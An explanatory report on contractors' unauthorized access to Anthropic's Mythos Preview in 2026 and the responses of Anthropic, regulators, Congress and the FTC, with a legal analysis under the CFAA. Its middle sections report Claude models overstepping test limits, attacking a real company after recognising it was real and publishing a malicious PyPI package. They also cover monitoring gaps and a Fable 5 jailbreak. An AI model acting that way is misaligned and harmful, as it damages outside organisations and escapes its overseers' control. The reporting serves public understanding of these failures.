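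Anthropic should also have some records, because requests to a hosted model have to reach the servers that run it. If Anthropic kept those records, it should be able to tell fairly easily when the group started, how much it used the models and which ones it used. The worker's claim about cybersecurity prompts would be harder to check, because that requires either the text of the prompts or the detectors' results. The detectors flagged even routine vulnerability searches, so an absence of alerts would support the claim if the detectors covered the vendor's traffic.

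Anthropic may not keep the text of every prompt. Some business customers want zero data retention, which means the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system the company introduced in September to combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Whether the vendor had zero data retention in April is not public, but it seems unlikely for evaluation work, since Anthropic would normally want to see the results it was paying for.

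If the group's prompts survive, Anthropic has the means to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, made after Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. Two weeks of prompts from a handful of people would be far less to search. But the overlooked set is a reason for caution about any finding that the group did nothing else. Investigators would need to know every account the group had used and search all of its transcripts.

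Even a complete set of logs would not establish the group's motive, because a person might request a website out of either curiosity or caution. The members' private messages would be better evidence, especially any in which they discussed what to avoid and why before Bloomberg published its story.

### Has anyone identified the group?

The vendor and Anthropic could probably identify the worker from the account used to reach the model. The other members would be harder to trace if they had no accounts of their own, and investigators might need Discord's records. A video game leak later in the year illustrates the kind of data a company can ask for. Bradbury (2026), in *GTA 6 leak hunt could expose data belonging to thousands*, reports that the publisher Take-Two demanded IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), phone numbers and device identifiers while trying to find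 who had leaked footage of the game. Discord users who had nothing to do with the leak also risked having their data exposed.

The Verge reported in April that nobody had publicly identified the group. Nobody appears to have named, charged or sued a member since then, and there seems to have been no later interview with the worker or statement from the group.

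## What did Anthropic find and change?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had gained unauthorized access to several of its models in April, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. The contractors had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a working key. This is very probably the access Bloomberg reported, although published accounts of the disclosure mention neither Bloomberg nor Discord. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The company has since described many security changes, but most respond to other incidents, in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems.

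### What Anthropic said in April

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. AFP received the statement directly, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) contains the same wording.

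Anthropic said it had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. Most outlets paraphrased this statement, so its exact wording is uncertain. SiliconANGLE reports "no indication" of either, while The Next Web reports "currently no evidence" and mentions effects only on Anthropic's "core systems".

Apart from the place of the alleged access, the statement confirmed none of the details that the contractor's worker had given Bloomberg.

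"No evidence" also means little on the first day of an investigation, because investigators may not have searched the logs yet. Anthropic didn't say in April which records it had checked.

### The findings published in August

Anthropic published its findings on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic confirmed after the tip that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the access ran through the vendor environment, not Anthropic's production API.

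Anthropic's findings closely match Bloomberg's story. Both accounts involve contract workers, a vendor environment, several models, and about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview in April. These similarities strongly suggest that they describe the same incident. The main difference is that Bloomberg's source described one contractor among a handful of hobbyists, whereas Anthropic found a few contractors, apparently at more than one vendor.

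In April, the most likely explanation of how the group got in was a missing check on which models the worker could request. If Anthropic's finding is about the same incident, that explanation needs correcting, because contractors had obtained a key they should not have had. The system would then have received a valid key that worked for Mythos Preview. The worker's story about guessing the model's location still fits, because someone with a key also needs an address and a model name. The key could also explain how the other members got in, since people can copy and share a key.

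Hackread's claim that vendors' API keys were involved therefore looks more credible than it did in April. The August reports contain nothing to support its claims about shared accounts and penetration testers.

The finding also makes the worker's claim about other models more credible. The key gave access to several models and probably worked for some time before Mythos Preview became available through it, so the contractors may have been using the others before 7 April. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is names those models or shows that they were unreleased.

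The two accounts don't describe what the contractors asked the models to do, either. In a September report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos. That is consistent with the worker's claim that the group never sent a hacking prompt, but it doesn't confirm it. A search for software flaws might not count as malicious, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's review covered traffic from its vendors.

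Anthropic reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks, so by its own account its reassurance in April held up. No outside investigator has published a check of the incident. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external audit of the risk reports but hadn't asked for one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only the part about models acting against their developers' intentions and is based solely on Anthropic's text.

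Nobody has publicly identified the vendors, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it dropped any. Daily Sabah reports that the company uses a small number of vendors to help with model development, though these could still involve a large number of people.

### A larger gap on the same platforms

Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted these people. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on any of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges.

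The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without going back to the transcripts. The contractors with the stolen key were therefore also using Mythos Preview without the biological filters.

Because of this gap, Anthropic would have seen no biological alerts from these platforms for eleven months, whatever people typed, so the lack of alerts could have been misleading. It isn't known whether the same setting affected the separate detectors for hacking.

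To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

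The review shows that Anthropic had kept the text of conversations on these platforms, so Anthropic may well have the prompts of the contractors who took the key. But the review was a search for conversations about biology, so it can't confirm that the Discord group stayed away from cybersecurity. It also may not have covered requests made directly with the key.

Anthropic admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and wrote that it now thought other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely. The company may have discovered the missing filters while investigating the stolen key, since both problems ended in April, but neither account links them.

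### Did Anthropic know before Bloomberg asked?

If the two incidents are the same, Anthropic's own monitoring did not detect the access. The tip could have come from Bloomberg's reporters asking for comment, or from someone else, such as a vendor or another member of the Discord channel.

Bloomberg published on 21 April, two weeks after 7 April, and the tip probably reached Anthropic that day or shortly before. If Anthropic had learned of the access a week earlier and contained it in 90 minutes, the group could not have kept using the model regularly in the way Bloomberg described.

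This is also the best available indication of when the access ended. Anthropic knew about the report by the time it issued its statement on 21 April. Assuming the 90 minutes ran from the tip, the group lost Mythos Preview that day or very early on 22 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but this isn't good evidence, because the claim came from Bloomberg's story of two days earlier and Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

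Anthropic responded quickly once someone reported the access, but it had apparently noticed nothing for about two weeks before that. The group's attempts to avoid attention may have helped it go unnoticed. A few people building websites would also have been hard to spot among thousands of contractors whose job was to test Anthropic's models.

### The incidents disclosed on 30 July

Anthropic had a second problem involving an outside company's systems that year, in which its own models gained unauthorized access. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes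 the findings.

Irregular, a company that helps AI developers measure their models' hacking skills, built the test environments. In each test, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and the instructions didn't limit where Claude could look.

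In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data from a working database. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued.

Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, found a document in its test environment with instructions for employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account there, and most email services required a phone number. It tried and failed to buy one, then found an email provider that didn't require it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that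 system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents more an operational failure than a problem with the models' behavior, because Claude kept reasoning that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment on 9 September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By then Anthropic had also found the fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

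In the Discord affair in April, people used a model without permission, and nothing suggests that the model did anything unusual. In the July cases, the evaluators had permission, but the models broke into organizations unrelated to the tests. Better control over who could use Mythos Preview would therefore not have prevented the July incidents, and cutting off the test machines from the internet would not have stopped the contractors.

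The vendors were probably different too. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three companies all involved one testing firm. But that firm, Irregular, was testing the models' behavior, and no public information connects it with the data-labeling contractors.

In both cases, though, Anthropic relied on a setup that was either at an outside company or shared with one, and did not notice that it was unsafe. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic also found out both times because of somebody else, through a tip in April and OpenAI's disclosure in July. Rep. Casar's office made a similar criticism in a letter to Anthropic, writing that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about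 seven months.

Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* raises the same objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. Anthropic had overlooked attacks on real websites in its own transcripts, so Zvi asks, "are you sure you would notice?" The question applies just as well to unauthorized users. Anthropic would presumably reply that it has added monitoring since then.

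### The security changes of 31 August

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists those additions. The post responds to the July incidents and to a separate one at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. It doesn't mention the April access, so none of the changes should be attributed to that access.

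The main new rules apply to outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced protections against hacking. Anthropic asked them to:

- run the tests in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each one;
- keep API keys outside that environment;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- state in every prompt which systems the model may touch;
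- monitor the model continuously and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

Only the rule about keys comes close to addressing the April failure, in which a flaw exposed a key to unauthorized people. In the post, that rule is meant to secure a test environment against the model inside it, but the same principle would apply to keeping keys away from contractors. As written, however, the rules cover cybersecurity testers, not data-labeling platforms. The monitoring rule wouldn't have helped much either, because it covers what the model does, not who uses it.

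Anthropic also described a broader security effort that began in early April, before Bloomberg's story. The company had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. The contractors' access to Mythos Preview overlapped with this effort.

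Some results of the drive would have had a limited effect on the April access. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, but the contractors reached neither. It required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, which stops an impostor service but not necessarily a person with a valid key. It also retired some shared internal services and old configurations. That could have removed a weakness like the one in the data collection platform, but Anthropic doesn't say that it did.

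Anthropic admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It promised further practices for partners that use Mythos 5. Like Mythos Preview, that model does not automatically block hacking requests.

The August risk report describes the measures most directly related to the April failure. Anthropic closed the contractors' route the day it learned of it, and the biological filters began running on the feedback platforms the same month. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch people using stolen accounts or keys. It had discovered several such attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time.

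## How did governments, lawmakers and banks react?

Governments and banks reacted mainly to Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and only slightly, if at all, to the Discord group's use of it. Finance officials in several countries had already met with banks about the model when Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April. In Washington, the Trump administration objected to a wider release of Mythos Preview in late April and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two newer models in June. No official publicly gave the group's access as a reason for either step. India's is the only government reported to have worried about the access, and that report is second-hand.

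### Before Bloomberg's report

The US government was the first to react. Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model's risks, according to the Reuters story in Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). The administration also wanted banks to use it to look for their own weaknesses, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that some on Wall Street had begun testing it. On 10 April, Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives.

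Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 14 April that central banks and regulators must quickly understand what Mythos meant for them. He said events in the Gulf had seemed like the latest challenge until he woke up to the news about Anthropic (The Star, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). The next day, two British ministers warned businesses in an open letter that Mythos was better at attacking computer systems than any model the government's AI Security Institute had tested.

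The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, planned to raise the subject in its regular contacts with bank staff and had not scheduled a special meeting with top management. A banking source told Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*) that by 21 April supervisors had asked banks whether they knew about the threat and could respond to it. South Korea's financial regulator had met security officials from financial firms the week before.

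None of these officials mentioned unauthorized access, and they almost certainly didn't know about it. Bloomberg had not yet published its story, and Anthropic seems to have learned of the access only around 21 April.

The banks were more worried about being left out. JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic had named as a user, but Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs told investors that they had the model too, and sources said the same of Bank of America and Citigroup. Some banks without it questioned whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get the model but that he thought it was right to limit access for now. Sims and colleagues published all this on the same day that Bloomberg reported that people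 outside the approved list were already using the model.

### The meetings of 22 to 24 April

The Bank of England's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group brings together financial firms and public authorities to prepare for disruptions. It met on 22 April, within a day of Bloomberg's report, but the timing was a coincidence, because Mythos had been on the agenda since at least 13 April.

The group concluded that the financial sector was "prepared" for new AI models and their risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) and the Reuters account in teiss' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. Neither article reports any remark by the group about unauthorized users.

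It was also generous of the industry to call itself "prepared" at that point. On 29 May, Bailey said that British banks still had not been able to use the model to check their systems (reported in teiss' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). They might have improved their defenses in other ways, but they had not tested them against the model that had prompted the meeting.

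India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met with banks on 23 April. They discussed how criminals might use AI to exploit software flaws, according to *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), from the public broadcaster News On AIR. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented and asked for a very high degree of vigilance.

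Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026) goes further. Vision IAS prepares candidates for India's civil service exams, and this is its summary of a newspaper article for them. The summary says that the report of unauthorized access "raised significant concerns" and that CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents, was monitoring the situation. It doesn't name anyone who expressed these concerns, and it is unclear whether they came up in the meeting or only in the article about it. ThePrint describes Bloomberg's report immediately before a passage headed "India's response", which makes it easy to assume that the breach prompted the meeting, but the passage begins with India's concerns about Mythos in general.

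The evidence from Japan is better because the government published transcripts. Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, took questions in Tokyo on the afternoon of 22 April, about ten hours after Bloomberg's story. She confirmed that she would meet with the central bank, the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange that Friday. In *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (Japan's FSA, 2026), she explained that a highly capable system may find vulnerabilities quickly and that malicious people could then exploit them.

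After the meeting on 24 April, Katayama announced a working group that she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. Reporters asked her about the threats from Mythos and whether the government would try to restrict such systems. She said Mythos's distribution was limited for the moment, but later systems might be open to everyone, like the Linux operating system, and she wasn't sure that anyone could stop them from spreading. She did not question whether Anthropic was guarding Mythos properly, and the transcript from Japan's FSA doesn't mention the Discord group, though it was an obvious example of how hard such models are to contain.

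### Contractors and the ECB's warnings

By May, the ECB had dropped its calmer tone. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory arm, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". No eurozone bank had Mythos Preview at the time, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, and talks between Brussels and Anthropic about access had stalled. The ECB still expected banks to assume attackers would have comparable AI tools.

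If a bank assumes that attackers will have a model as good as Mythos, a few unauthorized users in April make little difference to its preparations. It has to find and repair its software flaws quickly whether the attackers got the model from Anthropic, a competitor or a leak. The ECB considered the usual monthly cycle of software updates too slow.

It also wanted banks to examine their contractors. Bank supervisors had their own reasons for this, separate from the Discord group's entry through a contractor in April. A bank runs software from many outside suppliers, some of which are slow to repair flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw in a product that many banks use may be able to break into all of them, however well each has secured its own code. Smaller banks are especially exposed because they often pay other companies to run their systems. Elderson said supervisors would hold banks responsible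 for their contractors' security as well as their own.

In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had similar concerns and issued a joint warning on 15 May. *AI and Cyber Risk*, by the law firm CMS (2026), listed oversight of third parties among the areas where firms would have to act. It also cited a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that 48% of all data breaches involved a third party, 60% more than a year earlier. That figure covers breaches of every kind, so the problem would have existed without Mythos.

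The ECB was asking banks about flaws in products they had bought, but the contractor in the Discord case worked for Anthropic, not for a bank, and had more access than the job allowed. A bank could have audited all its suppliers without finding a problem at a company that labeled data for Anthropic.

On 7 July the ECB followed up its expectations with a formal request, asking the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks for action plans by 31 October, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). Each plan had to cover quick measures, such as faster repair of flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and slower ones, such as replacing old technology. Banks also had to identify where they relied on outside software, get assurances from their technology suppliers and review the contract terms that govern changes to those suppliers' systems. The Next Web had earlier reported that banks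 had until the end of 2026 to show they were ready, which may refer to a later stage than the plans.

The ECB's letter relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that already required financial firms to manage technology risks and include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The ECB therefore didn't need a breach at Anthropic to justify asking about contractors. According to Linklaters, the ECB wrote because of how quickly new models could find vulnerabilities.

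Other European authorities published papers on the subject and, if anything, were asking for more people to have access. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that the leading AI companies were concentrated overseas and that a poorly resourced institution could endanger the rest. The European Commission promised a guide by the end of the year on how AI companies could give European organizations access to models for defensive work.

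### The White House objects to wider access

The US government had a large say in who got Mythos Preview. Japan's government and some Japanese financial institutions received it in June, and Katayama said this followed an agreement with the US Treasury. According to Japan's FSA (2026), Bessent had told her three weeks earlier that getting access would take about two weeks.

On 29 April, eight days after Bloomberg's report on the Discord group, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. An administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

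The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP story based on the Journal's reporting, says the White House opposed the expansion because of security concerns and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the second reason in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government.

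The news reports don't establish that the Discord group's access prompted the security objection. Lowenkron and Anderson write that the access "underscored" the risk, but they don't attribute this comment to the official. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says the breach had "intensified government anxiety" about more users, but doesn't name or quote anyone in the government who felt that way. AFP mentions the unauthorized access further down its story as a separate event.

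The April access may still have played some part. The published accounts don't explain what the security concerns were. An official who opposed adding 70 organizations could have cited Anthropic's recent failure to keep track of a few people at its vendors, but there is no evidence that anyone in the White House made this argument.

Anthropic announced its own limit on access on 7 April. The White House objection, first reported three weeks later, was to a later expansion of access. CMS therefore gets the order of events wrong when it writes that Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organizations following a White House request.

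### The South Korean telecom company

Anthropic and the administration then tried to agree on a longer list, which led to a more serious dispute. According to Gyu's (2026) summary of Washington Post reporting, *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model*, Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organizations, which the administration approved. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had received access, but did not identify them for several days. Officials began to consider export controls, which legally restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners.

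They were particularly alarmed to find a South Korean telecom company that they suspected of ties to China. The magazine Wired later identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company was one of roughly 150 organizations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to withdraw SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately.

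The accounts differ slightly on how close this came to an export order. Wired reported that nobody threatened Anthropic with export controls at that stage. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered them but held off once the company had lost its access. Both accounts could be true if the officials discussed the idea only among themselves.

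The public evidence against SK Telecom itself is thin. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It once owned about 6.6% of the state-owned carrier China Unicom but sold the stake in 2009. The concern was mostly about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied any ties to China and said the anonymous claims "lack verified facts". The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that South Korea's three big carriers all denied any connection to the US decision.

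Unlike the Discord group, SK Telecom had Anthropic's permission. Officials in the SK Telecom case objected to Anthropic's choice of partner and to how slowly it named the others. Tighter security at Anthropic's vendors might have stopped the Discord group, but it would not have addressed either objection.

### The June export order

On Friday 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

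The government's letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Duncan reports that the department relied on its power over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. The safeguards mattered because Fable 5 was the version for the general public.

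The warning had come from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. Its researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information it was supposed to withhold, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials the day before the order, according to Fortune (2026). It was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It wrote that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic obviously wanted its products back online, but about 100 security professionals also called for the government to lift the controls, arguing in an open letter that models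 of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House imposed the limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune reported that officials had concerns about "unauthorized Chinese access". Readers could easily assume that the suspected group and the "unauthorized users" of April were the same people.

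Albergotti's source probably didn't mean the Discord group, since nothing in Bloomberg's account connects it with China. The source more likely meant SK Telecom, because officials had complained about its alleged Chinese ties only days earlier. The Decoder, summarizing Wired, attributes the order to the combination of SK Telecom's access and the flaws in Fable 5. But Anthropic had approved SK Telecom, so "unauthorized" would be a loose description unless officials meant that they had not approved the company themselves. The source could also have meant another group.

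The choice of models is further evidence that the order was not a response to the April breach. The Discord group had used Mythos Preview, and the order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that access to its other models would not change. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later some early testers still had Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. It would have been odd for officials responding to the April breach to leave that model available to foreign users. The breach may have made officials trust Anthropic less, but nobody has said so.

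The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronext.

The Commerce Department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

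### What members of Congress asked

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the order. They asked what risk his department had seen and whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment. Five senators wrote to the administration about the order on 3 August. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes the official reason as an undisclosed security concern that later turned out to be "a narrow jailbreak finding".

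The senators worried that sudden, unexplained restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They asked the administration what legal authority it had, what its standards were for imposing and lifting restrictions, and how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They cited the July escape of OpenAI's models as an example of what could go wrong. They did not mention the April access, although it would have supported their point that powerful models need clear rules.

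A third letter, sent on 10 August by Representative Greg Casar and 21 other House members to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concerns the three break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's security tests (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed those break-ins on 30 July. This letter is easier to confuse with the Discord affair because it also concerns "unauthorized access" that involved an outside company and dated back to April 2026, but the shared month is a coincidence.

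Casar and the other members asked 17 questions, including when each incident began, what the models had been told to do, why Irregular had noticed nothing, and how the models had tried to get money. Even their broadest questions were about models. They asked how often in the past year a model inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container, and whether an Anthropic model had affected other companies in similar ways. Anthropic could have answered both of these questions in full without mentioning a contractor who used a model without permission.

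Four days after the letter, Anthropic published its finding that contractors had used Mythos Preview and other models without permission. Casar did not add the matter to his inquiry. In his follow-up of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen suspicious network traffic before 23 July, and whether Anthropic would publish a technical report as detailed as OpenAI's. He gave Anthropic until 15 September to fully answer the original questions, which were all about the tests.

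### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

A spokesperson for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks from their products. The investigation may cover the April access, but the FTC hasn't said so. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation started before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

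The incidents that came to light in late July therefore can't have started it. The Discord group's access was publicly known by then and could have contributed, but so could many other complaints about AI products. The agency has not explained what prompted it to act.

On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents. A source told Axios that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. "Security incidents" could include the contractors' access, but neither the source nor the agency mentioned it. A spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) but declined to say more.

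The FTC can act here against unfair or deceptive business practices. If it did examine the April access, the marketing materials could matter most, because Anthropic had told the public that only selected organizations could use Mythos Preview. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organizations later. Those could include the vendors whose contractors gained access, though Axios' source did not say which organizations would receive them.

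## Was the access illegal, and did anyone have to report it?

If contractors exploited a flaw to get a key they weren't supposed to have, as Anthropic reported in August, their use of Mythos Preview was probably a federal crime. The case is much weaker if the contractor's worker only used an ordinary login that happened to give access to the model. Either way, Anthropic almost certainly didn't have to report the access to California or New York, and probably didn't have to report it to the European Union. Their reporting rules mostly cover deaths, enormous losses and stolen model weights.

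### What the hacking law prohibits

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, though prosecutors can also use other statutes against cybercrime (Berris, *Cybercrime and the Law*, 2023). The CFAA's broadest offense, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from practically any computer connected to the internet.

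Access "without authorization" mainly applies to people who have no permission to use the computer. Someone who does have permission "exceeds authorized access" by using the computer to get information they have no right to get. Prosecutors would probably accuse the worker, who was allowed to use some Anthropic models, of exceeding authorized access, and the other members of access without authorization.

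A model's answer probably counts as information obtained from a computer, since reading data on a screen counts as obtaining it, and the answer comes from Anthropic's servers like any other data. A defendant might object that the answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, but that argument is fairly weak.

People gained the access in April, so the question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is only whether they had authorization. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses whether a company can be liable under the Act when an autonomous AI agent does the hacking, a harder question raised by the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

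### What counts as off limits

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States*, decided by the Supreme Court in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database he was allowed to use for work. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) argued in its brief that he had exceeded his authorized access, because his access was solely for law enforcement and he used it to get confidential records for cash.

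The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Using permitted access for a bad reason isn't enough. The majority compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. It warned that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer against the employer's policy.

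Under *Van Buren*, a worker whom Anthropic had cleared to evaluate Mythos Preview would not have broken the CFAA by building websites with it for fun. If the worker was cleared only for other models, Mythos Preview was arguably off limits. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract or policy can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

The law is unclear on the access the worker described to Bloomberg. Suppose the worker requested Mythos Preview from an ordinary evaluation account, and the server answered because nobody had set up a check for that model. If only technical barriers count, the worker was authorized to use the model and committed no crime by doing so. If written rules also count, an instruction to evaluate only certain models could have made the access unauthorized. Prosecutors might not bring such a case, because a May 2022 Justice Department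 policy limits charges of exceeding authorized access to cases where code or configuration, and not just a contract or workplace policy, separates the forbidden area from the permitted one.

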